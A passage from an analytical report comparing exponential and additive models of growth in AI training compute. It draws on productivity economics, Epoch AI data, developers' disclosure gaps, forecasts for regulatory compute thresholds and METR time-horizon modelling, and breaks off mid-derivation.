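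Statisticians can adjust the Box-Cox likelihood for related observations. *Profile likelihoods for parameters in Gaussian geostatistical models* (2023) does this for measurements taken at nearby places, which tend to resemble each other. It replaces the sum of squared residuals with one that gives less weight to repeated information. The analyst has to estimate how closely the observations are related, and five models are far too few for that. Epoch AI's full database might be enough, with models grouped by developer and date.

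A single λ can also mislead if the growth rate changed during the period. When exponential growth slows from one constant rate to another, as it seems to have done for frontier compute around 2018, the growth rate is lower when compute is high. A Box-Cox fit to the whole period would therefore tend to give a positive λ, even though growth was exponential both before and after the break. The speed-up around 2010 would have the opposite effect on a longer series and push λ below zero. An analyst who wants to know the form of growth today should fit λ to recent years alone, or let the slope change at a break date and estimate λ at the same time.

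### The dispute over economic productivity

Economists have debated the same question about total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Growth theory usually assumes that TFP grows exponentially, but Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it rises by a constant amount each year.

In his simplest test, he imagines two forecasters in 1983 with data on US productivity since 1947. One fits a straight line, the other fits an exponential, and both predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential predicted far too much growth. Productivity had risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level, so its percentage growth rate kept falling.

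Philippon then repeated the exercise with forecasts made every year from 1900 on. Each forecaster updated an estimate of the trend as new data arrived, giving the latest year a weight of 5%, and predicted productivity 10 or 20 years ahead. The errors below are relative to average productivity over the period.

| Forecasts | Additive error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| US, 10 years ahead | 0.086 | 0.107 |
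| US, 20 years ahead | 0.145 | 0.209 |
| Average of 23 countries, 10 years ahead | 0.130 | 0.171 |

The additive forecasts were better in all 23 countries. Philippon relied on forecasts because he considers fit within the sample almost useless for this question. Additive and exponential curves fit US productivity from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. Over 130 years of US income per person, a quadratic curve had an R-squared only 1% higher than an exponential, yet the exponential was off by about $8,000, or 13%, at the end of the period.

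He has a point, but it is stronger for productivity than for compute. US productivity has only roughly tripled since 1947, and over that small a range, slow exponential growth is hard to distinguish from linear growth. No straight line comes close to fitting the whole record of training compute since 2012. Over shorter periods, such as from GPT-4 to Grok 4, his warning applies to compute too.

### How much depended on the error model

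A few weeks later, *report likelihood ratios*, a post on the LessWrong forum, criticised Philippon for not saying how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. The post calculated this ratio for US productivity since 1954. When the only parameters were a growth rate and an error size, the data were about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the other, a difference of 3.9 log-likelihood units.

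Most of that lead had little to do with the trend and came from yearly growth rates becoming steadier since 1954, which economists call the Great Moderation. An additive model with errors of constant size predicts this, because the same absolute error becomes a smaller percentage as productivity rises. The exponential model assumed errors of a constant percentage, so it didn't predict steadier growth. When the author let the size of the errors drift over time in both models, the factor fell from 50 to 1.56. Starting from even odds, that gives the additive model a probability of only 61%.

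Errors of constant size helped the additive model of productivity. The same problem arose in the compute example, but there it hurt the additive model.

The post also looked at a longer British series, which Philippon had described with straight lines that change slope around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The author gave an exponential model the same number of breaks and parameters, and it came out ahead by a factor of 3,742. The author didn't trust that number, because the fitting software had trouble finding the best break dates. Even so, a fair comparison has to allow both models the same number of breaks, because a line with enough breaks can follow any curve.

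One commenter asked why the choice was only between a line and an exponential, when polynomial curves lie between them. A power transform includes those curves, with quadratic growth at λ = 0.5 and cubic growth at λ = 1/3.

Philippon proposed that productivity grows by a constant amount each year within an era, but that a major technology such as electricity occasionally raises that amount in proportion to the level already reached. He put the chance of such a change at 0.5% to 1% a year. If one came every year, growth would be exponential. Training compute might also combine the two forms, with new clusters bringing large proportional jumps, but nobody has tested this.

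### A stricter test of productivity

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reran the comparison with likelihoods. They let the trend drift over time in both models and used each model to produce a probability distribution for productivity ten years ahead. A model's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the values that later occurred, so higher scores mean better forecasts. The difference between the two models' scores can be read like a difference in log-likelihood.

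The additive model started with a probability of only 10%. US data up to 1960 did little to change that, partly because growth sped up in the 1930s and made a straight line look curved. Data from the 1970s on strongly favored the additive model, and its probability ended near 100%. The average squared error of its ten-year forecasts was 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model.

Jones and colleagues also addressed the main objection from the LessWrong post. They allowed the size of the errors to change three times in both models, and the additive model still received nearly all the weight. This makes it unlikely that the Great Moderation alone explains the result, but it doesn't settle the matter, because they used a longer period and a different forecasting test than the post did.

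Their ten-year forecasts overlap, so one surprising decade affects many scores, and adding the scores up exaggerates the evidence. To reduce this effect, they multiplied the difference in scores by 0.25 before converting it into a probability. They noted that noisy data can easily produce a difference of 3 units, which would look like odds of 20 to 1 without this adjustment. The log scale's lead is only slightly larger, at 3.4 units, when GPT-3 is excluded.

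Internationally, the additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. The table of errors shows Greece as the exception, but the text names Ireland. The test was inconclusive for China, where growth accelerated around 1980. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Jones and colleagues make a more careful claim, calling US growth "conditionally additive".

None of this is evidence that compute grows additively, since productivity could grow additively while compute grows multiplicatively. The dispute is useful for its methods, especially testing each model on years left out of its fit.

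### Testing compute on later models

Jones and colleagues also estimated how long such a test takes. If the starting growth rate is known to be 2% a year and measurements have a typical error of 1%, it takes about 10 years for a line and an exponential to differ by twice that error.

Compute grows so much faster that testing it could take far less time. Suppose its initial growth rate is 4.4x a year and the estimates meet Epoch AI's "Confident" standard, meaning they are accurate to within a factor of 3. By this report's calculation, the exponential and the line would be two typical errors apart in a little under two years, when the exponential would have risen about 14-fold and the line less than fourfold. A real test would take longer, because nobody knows the starting rate exactly and models differ for reasons other than estimation error.

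The earlier projection from GPT-3 and GPT-4 to Grok 3 was a small test of this kind. Adding Gemini Ultra to the fit and Grok 4 to the targets gives these predictions:

| Model | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 5.5e25 | 3.1e26 | 4.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | 6.0e25 | 5.5e26 | 5e26 |

Both additive predictions are too low by a factor of about eight. The multiplicative predictions are a third too low for Grok 3 and a tenth too high for Grok 4. Because the two models came from one company within five months, the multiplicative predictions are closer to one successful forecast than to two. Grok was also chosen as the target after the results were known.

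## How the answer depends on the period, the models counted and missing data

Published growth rates for training compute since 2010 range from about 3x to 7x a year, even though most come from the same Epoch AI database. Analysts get different rates because they choose different periods, count different models and use different statistics to summarise them. Since 2024, the companies that train the largest models have also published fewer figures.

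### The period

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for different periods. Each comes from fitting a single straight line on a log plot, except the last, which is the rate after the break in the kinked curve.

| Models | Period | Yearly factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7x–3.8x |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x–11.8x |
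| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 5.9x–8.0x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |

Moving the end date from June 2020 to May 2024 raises the growth rate for notable models and lowers it for frontier models, so whether growth appears to be speeding up or slowing down depends on which group is counted. For frontier models, the intervals for the two rates don't overlap, although the longer record contains all of the shorter one.

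The estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 says very little. At 1.5x a year, compute would be growing no faster than it did before 2010, while 11.8x is slightly above the rate OpenAI reported in 2018. The interval is so wide because of how the error in a fitted slope depends on the data:

standard error = σ / (s × √n)

Here σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, s is the standard deviation of the release dates and n is the number of models. A shorter window reduces both s and n, and the slope of the line is harder to estimate from fewer models released closer together. If developers release models at a steady pace, halving the window multiplies the error by 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The window that starts in February 2022 is about a sixth as long as the full record, and its interval is nine times as wide on a log scale.

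Scatter around the trend also makes the growth rate harder to estimate. Judging by Epoch AI's cross-validation errors, notable models typically lie a factor of about 60 above or below the trend, and frontier models a factor of about 5. If nine models a year join the frontier group, a rough calculation with the formula, which Epoch did not publish, implies that it takes about six years of data to tell growth of 4x a year from growth of 5x. Consistent with this, the current estimate for language models covers about six years and has an interval of 4x to 6x.

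### Which models count

Before 2024, Epoch AI classed a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from the same two-year window. On data up to May 2024, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x), compared with 5.3x for the running top ten.

One likely reason is that the old rule selects a roughly constant share of models, about the top fifth if the logarithms of their compute are normally distributed, while the newer rule selects a constant number. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models with compute estimates had grown 18% a year since 2010, so the top ten has become more selective. It included fairly ordinary models in the early years and only exceptional ones later, which makes its trend steeper. Both rules are valid, but the top ten is better for forecasting the very largest runs.

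The estimated growth rate hardly depends on how many top models are counted. Epoch AI found a rate between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for every group from the top 5 to the top 20. These 16 results are weaker evidence than 16 independent estimates would be, because the larger groups include the models in the smaller ones.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind released in 2017, affect the answer more than the number of models counted does. Their effect depends on which curve is fitted.

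| Curve | Rate with the AlphaGo systems | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.3x |
| Kinked exponential, after the break | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Exponential with a jump, after the break | 4.4x | 4.8x |

The two systems barely affect a single line fitted to 14 years of data. But in the kinked curve, they raise the end of the first piece, just before the break in January 2018. The second piece has to start where the first one ends, so it starts higher and rises more slowly. After five years, compute growing at 3.3x a year would be less than a third of what it would be at 4.2x a year.

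Epoch AI excluded the two systems because it considers training on simulated games untypical of modern machine learning. That argument is weaker now that developers also train language models on the models' own output. But the exclusion may not matter, because AlphaGo Zero would hardly distort the trend if Epoch's later and much lower figure for its training compute is right.

Counting the best models instead of the largest changes the answer far more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Even a threefold rise over that period would be growth of only about 1.6x a year, while the compute of the largest models was growing about 5x a year. The rates differed because the models trained with the most compute were no longer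 always the most capable.

### What a yearly median can show

The growth factors of 48x and 1.35x in *AI Sovereignty* come from the median notable model of each year. The paper's supplement also gives figures for the mean and the largest model, which lead to quite different conclusions.

| Training compute of notable models | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023–24 | Growth, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
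| Median | 6.3e22 | 3.0e24 | 4.1e24 | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean | 2.1e24 | 6.2e24 | 4.0e25 | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Largest | 5.0e25 | 3.8e25 | 5.0e26 | 0.76x | 13x |
| Number of models | 65 | 48 | 37 | | |

Median training compute almost stopped growing in 2025, while growth in the mean and the maximum sped up. Over the two years, the median grew by an average of 8.0x a year, the mean by 4.4x and the maximum by 3.2x.

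Median training compute can rise without any developer using more compute, because the median also depends on which models are counted. Suppose a database lists 40 small models at 1e22 FLOP and 25 large ones at 3e24 FLOP in one year. If the next year's list has only 10 small models but is otherwise the same, the median rises from 1e22 to 3e24 FLOP, a factor of 300.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2024. The smallest model in the 2023 sample was trained with 4.9e16 FLOP, and the smallest in the 2024 sample with about 12,000 times as much. That fits a change in the kinds of model counted better than it fits a 48-fold expansion by developers.

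The 1.35x growth estimate for 2025 is also imprecise. If compute varies by about one order of magnitude around the median, samples of 48 and 37 models give a 90% margin of error of nearly a factor of three in either direction, so the median's true growth could be anywhere from about 0.5x to almost 4x.

A median is less sensitive than a mean to an error in a single estimate. Grok 4 accounts for a third of all the compute in the 2025 sample, so an error in its estimate would change the mean a lot but wouldn't change the median. If the inclusion criteria are stable and the data reasonably complete, a median is a good measure of growth in the typical notable model's training compute, but it can't show growth at the frontier.

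### What developers disclose

Outsiders know less about training compute than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they make public, lists training compute among the subjects companies are most opaque about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

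According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Both standard ways of estimating compute depend on such figures. Because others can estimate training compute independently, Stanford HAI still reports that it has continued to rise.

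Those estimates seem to cover a shrinking share of notable models, from well over half in 2023 to less than half in 2025. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Stanford HAI counts 80 notable models from the United States and China alone in 2025, but *AI Sovereignty* found compute figures for only 37 models from that year in a February 2026 copy of Epoch's data. The counts may follow slightly different rules, and some of the missing figures will be added later.

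The missing compute data is concentrated among the leading developers. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It gave nine of its estimates its highest precision label, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models had no estimate, and all of them came from OpenAI (including o1 and o3) or Google DeepMind (including Gemini 2.5 Pro).

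Companies sometimes give hints about training compute. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reproduced in Willison, 2025). From comments like this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, a difference of more than a year's growth at 5x per year.

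Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works less well for recent models. Reasoning models such as o1 use extra compute when they answer, so a high score need not mean a large training run, and Epoch AI doesn't use the method for them. Epoch AI also chose not to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the estimate would probably have been too high. Training methods improve over time, so a later model can reach the same score with less compute.

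Inferring training compute from a model's scores risks circular reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that most compute estimates for the largest recent training runs are informal and may partly reflect other estimated trends, such as the rate of efficiency gains. If an analyst assumes that training efficiency triples each year when it actually quadruples, the annual growth factor for compute inferred from scores will be a third too high.

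Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute vary with the method used. The figure of 6.4e25 FLOP comes from its benchmark scores. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump" that required more than one computing cluster. If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the total was about 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI itself later expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. This also suggests a figure well above 6.4e25 FLOP.

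The difference reverses the result of the earlier projection from GPT-3 and GPT-4 to February 2025. If GPT-4.5 was trained with 2e26 FLOP, its compute would be closer to the multiplicative prediction than to the additive one.

The size of xAI's largest training run is also disputed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls suggestions that xAI completed a 1e27 FLOP run dubious and mentions other estimates closer to 1e26. Epoch puts Grok 4 at 5e26. From GPT-3 to July 2025, training compute would have grown 3.1x a year if the largest run used 1e26 FLOP, 4.3x if it used 5e26 and 4.9x if it used 1e27.

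### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then improves its answers, partly through reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Until recently, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training.

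Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods for reasoning models that gave much better returns. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

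This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that it lacked time. Post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

Chips were also in short supply. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 H100s for months, and that even a 1e27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. He said that giving about half of the company's chips to one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

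Epoch AI expected the smaller runs to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it after eight months. Tripling post-training compute then roughly doubles total training compute, and further triplings soon come close to tripling the total. Epoch also said that a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent the return to larger runs.

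OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's research summary, which covers datasets launched that month, gives no compute figure for it and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Even if GPT-6 Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, that alone would be weak evidence for constant-factor growth. GPT-6 Astra came out about 18 months after GPT-4.5, and growth of 5x a year would multiply compute by 11 in that time.

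### Compute outside the final run

The GPT-5 comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. According to its documentation, Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main total, and its analysis of frontier growth since 2018 excludes fine-tuned models. These rules made little difference when post-training used about 1% of total training compute, but they matter much more if post-training uses as much compute as pretraining.

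Reinforcement learning also complicates estimates that start from hardware. The model has to generate many attempts, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and their appendix uses a lower range of 1–10%. If a developer runs all its chips at 30% utilisation and then moves half of their time to work at 10%, its measured compute falls by a third even though it uses just as much hardware.

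Synthetic data makes a model's training compute harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Denain and Wu don't count the generation of synthetic data as part of the final run, but the high AlphaGo figures include the compute for the simulated games that produced the training data. A series that mixes the two conventions will understate growth if developers rely more on synthetic data over time.

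Experiments are the largest omission. Denain and Wu compared the cost of three companies' final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. They took the Chinese companies' totals from filings for their January 2026 stock-market listings, and converted each released model's FLOP into dollars.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
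|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run spending comes from a single rough estimate for the video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share is 12.2%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments use chips less efficiently.

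Counting only final training runs gives a lower figure for compute each year, but it changes the growth rate only if those runs' share of research compute changes. For example, if research compute grows 5x in a year while that share falls from 20% to 10%, compute for final runs grows only 2.5x.

The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to final training runs has probably fallen. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. About half of its compute went to research and training in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. Even if the 2024 share had been 100%, the capacity for research and training would have more than doubled. Over the same period, OpenAI's flagship training run probably became smaller. A slowdown in final runs is therefore poor evidence that developers have stopped expanding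 the compute they use to develop models.

### How missing runs can look like a slowdown

Missing data could make exponential growth look additive, but only if the gaps follow a particular pattern. Hypothetically, this could happen if the largest run grew fivefold every year, but outsiders could estimate compute only for models that used a smaller and smaller fraction of that run's compute.

| Year | Largest run | Largest run with a public estimate | Second as a share of first |
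|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 125 | 4 | 3.2% |

The public series is a perfect straight line although real growth is exponential, which requires disclosure to get worse every year. If instead the leading developers stopped publishing at one point, and the best remaining estimates were always for models a tenth as large, the public record would stop growing for about 17 months and then grow fivefold a year again.

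The training compute record has not changed since Grok 4 in July 2025. Additive growth doesn't match this either, because a straight line from GPT-4 through Grok 4 would have reached about 7.4e26 FLOP by September 2026.

Undisclosed runs could explain the gap, but there is also some evidence of a real pause. If the largest run had grown 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have passed 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2025, but You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. A run of exactly 1e27 FLOP in January 2027 would put growth since Grok 4 at about 1.6x a year. However, You was making a forecast, and only about pretraining, so a run with a great deal of reinforcement learning could have passed 1e27 FLOP sooner.

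The way analysts chart the data can also hide a decline. Poleg's chart shows the running maximum, the largest estimate published up to each month, so it can rise or stay flat but cannot fall. When OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, the record, which xAI already held, did not change. The chart would show the same flat line for a year whether every developer trained smaller models or they all kept matching the record.

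A running maximum also tends to preserve overestimates. Suppose that five models used the same amount of compute and that each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.2 times too high. It then stays the record until someone revises it or a larger estimate replaces it. If compute is growing 5x a year, that error can hide nearly six months of growth.

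## What each form of growth implies for forecasts

Two curves can match over the past few years and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred in 2030. This difference affects forecasts of compute, of how many models regulations will cover, and of how soon AI systems will complete long tasks.

### Four curves through the same two models

The table extends four curves that pass through Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 (2e25 FLOP in March 2023) and Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP in July 2025). λ is the power-transform parameter. The calculation is this report's own.

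| Form | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2030 | Reaches 1,000 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative (λ = 0) | 4.0e27 | 1.6e28 | 2.6e29 | March 2028 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.6e27 | 6.7e27 | 3.6e28 | April 2029 |
| Quadratic (λ = 0.5) | 1.2e27 | 1.7e27 | 3.3e27 | late 2040 |
| Additive (λ = 1) | 8.1e26 | 1.0e27 | 1.4e27 | about 2119 |

The multiplicative forecast is 5 times the additive one in January 2027 and 180 times in January 2030. Both curves use the same data, so the whole gap comes from the form of growth. Even a curve with λ = 0.1, which is close to exponential, gives a 2030 forecast one-seventh as large as the multiplicative one. On that curve, growth slows from 5.1x a year at GPT-4's release to 3.3x at Grok 4's and 2.2x by January 2030.

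The forecast depends less on the growth rate than on the form of growth. If compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4, as in the multiplicative curve, it reaches 2.6e29 FLOP in January 2030. At 5x a year it reaches 7.0e29, which is 2.7 times as much. Epoch's interval for the recent rate, 4x to 6x, gives 2.6e29 to 1.6e30, a factor of about 6. The five-model example put λ between about −0.06 and 0.06, and that range gives 6.6e28 to 3.6e30, a factor of 55. With λ = −0.1, the forecast is 3e32 FLOP and the curve reaches infinity in August 2031, so a hyperbolic curve is unsuitable for forecasts that far ahead.

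The forecast also depends on the starting point. If Grok 4 was still the largest training run in September 2026 and growth of 4x a year resumed then, training compute would reach only about 5e28 FLOP by January 2030.

Chip supply gives a rough check on these numbers. A six-month run of 2.6e29 FLOP would need about 55 million H100-equivalents, assuming each runs at 30% of a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s. That is 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2029 if chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, but 31% if spending on chips stays flat and only their performance per dollar improves. The multiplicative forecast therefore depends on chip supply continuing to multiply.

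The additive forecast's run of 1.4e27 FLOP, by contrast, would need only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as xAI's Colossus 1 data centre already has. For additive growth to hold until 2030, developers would have to leave most of their existing hardware out of their largest runs.

### When the trend costs more than the economy

Extrapolation can also show that a trend cannot continue. In the Georgetown policy brief *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend and calculated the cost of training a model on it. They assumed that developers rented Google's TPU v3 chips at list price and ran them at full speed, for about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the US gross domestic product (GDP) by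 June 2026.

Cheaper computing barely delayed that date. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. When training compute doubles every 3.4 months, each doubling of compute per dollar delays the date by only 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser found a similar limit in chip supply. By December 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If their estimate of supply was ten times too low, the trend would reach that limit only a year later.

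The brief concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Its own figures show that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date, although the brief also describes the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. The trend line passed 1e26 FLOP in early 2022, but the first model Epoch AI estimated above that level was Grok 3, three years later. By June 2026, the line would have reached about 5e30 FLOP, 10,000 times Grok 4's compute.

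Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. They expected future progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in compute. Developers improved both, but they also kept increasing training compute by about 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. The cost calculation shows that growth of 11.5x a year could not last, but not whether slower exponential growth, additive growth or no growth would follow.

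The same test still limits the current trend, but at a later date. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, and training costs have been growing 3.5x a year. At that pace, by this report's calculation, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP in about 2034.

### Letting the growth rate taper

A forecaster can build the expected slowdown into the curve. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, compared constant growth with a projection in which growth in training costs tapers off. Both projections start from GPT-4, which he dates to 2022, the year its training finished. He puts its training cost at $50 million.

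In the constant version, compute doubles every 7 months, from 2.3e26 FLOP in 2024 to 2.8e29 FLOP in 2030. Costs double every 9.7 months, and the final training run costs $50 billion by 2030. In the tapered version, the doubling time for costs grows by 1.5 months every year, so costs reach $1 billion by 2027, $10 billion by 2033 and $100 billion by 2041. The taper delays a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by only two years, from 2028 to 2030.

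Scharre's taper, which he calls arbitrary, makes costs grow as a power of time, because the doubling time rises by a fixed amount every year. With his numbers the power is about 5.5, which corresponds to a power transform with λ = 0.18 (this report's algebra). This form applies only to costs. Compute grows faster because he assumes chips keep improving, although he also models a case in which improvement stops around 2031.

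His 2030 figure nearly matches the 2.6e29 in the table above, but this is partly a coincidence, because he uses growth of 3.3x a year instead of 4x and starts from an earlier date.

### How many models will cross a legal threshold

Some laws apply to models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, so regulators need to know how many models will exceed it. The EU AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, used 1e26.

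Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the number of models by forecasting total AI compute and dividing it among models. They assumed that the total grows 4.1x a year, a weighted average of 3.4x, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3x, the annual growth in total training compute in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower figure three times the weight. In their projection, developers use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90%.

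The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 runs of the calculation, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 1e27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| 1e28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–8 |

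More models cross each threshold every year, but the percentage growth falls. The number of models above 1e25 FLOP roughly doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028, so exponential growth in compute does not produce exponential growth in model counts.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker than the considerable evidence they claim for the forecast, because they had fitted the model to data that included those four years.

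Epoch AI built a similar forecasting model, which counts only notable AI models that had a new training run. It starts from the largest run and works down to smaller ones, rather than starting from total compute. Its three cases differ in spending, the number of AI models, and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest.

| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
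| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median case, the largest run's compute grows 4.6x a year until 2030. Epoch AI originally assumed $300 billion for the median case and $2 trillion for the aggressive case, but lowered both after finding that all the models together would need too much electricity.

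In the conservative case, chips keep improving after spending on the largest cluster levels off, so compute growth isn't additive. Only the number of notable models rises by a constant amount each year.

Additive growth would lower the forecast number of models far more at high compute thresholds than at low ones. On the additive curve through GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest run stays near 1e27 FLOP from 2026 to 2028, about ten times the 1e26 threshold. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run, whatever its size. If that held, about 15 new models a year would cross 1e26 FLOP, for a total of around 50 by the end of 2028, compared with their median of 81. The estimate of 50 is a rough calculation, not theirs. No model would reach 1e28 FLOP until about 2071.

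The true number of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP could be higher than 50. If the leading developers slowed to adding a constant amount of compute, other developers would find it easier to come within a factor of ten of their training compute.

The form of growth also determines how often regulators must revise a compute threshold. Suppose a law is meant to cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If compute grows 4x a year, the threshold would have to rise tenfold every 20 months. On the additive curve, the first tenfold increase after Grok 4 would take nearly 22 years, so a fixed FLOP threshold would work almost as well as one tied to the largest run.

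A threshold tied to the largest run keeps the workload stable under either form of growth. Kumar and Manning note that whether such a threshold is preferable depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. If absolute compute matters, raising the threshold would exempt models that are still dangerous. Better algorithms complicate this further because they let later models do more with the same compute.

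### Task length when compute slows

Forecasts of AI capabilities also often rely on compute trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a task takes a human. At 50% reliability, this length, called the model's time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

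Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The other describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^κ

E is the compute used for experiments, and β and κ are positive constants. (κ is λ in the paper.) More experiments speed up improvement, while β represents ideas becoming harder to find. The equation does not include researchers' labour.

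Taking logarithms of the equation for Y and differentiating gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

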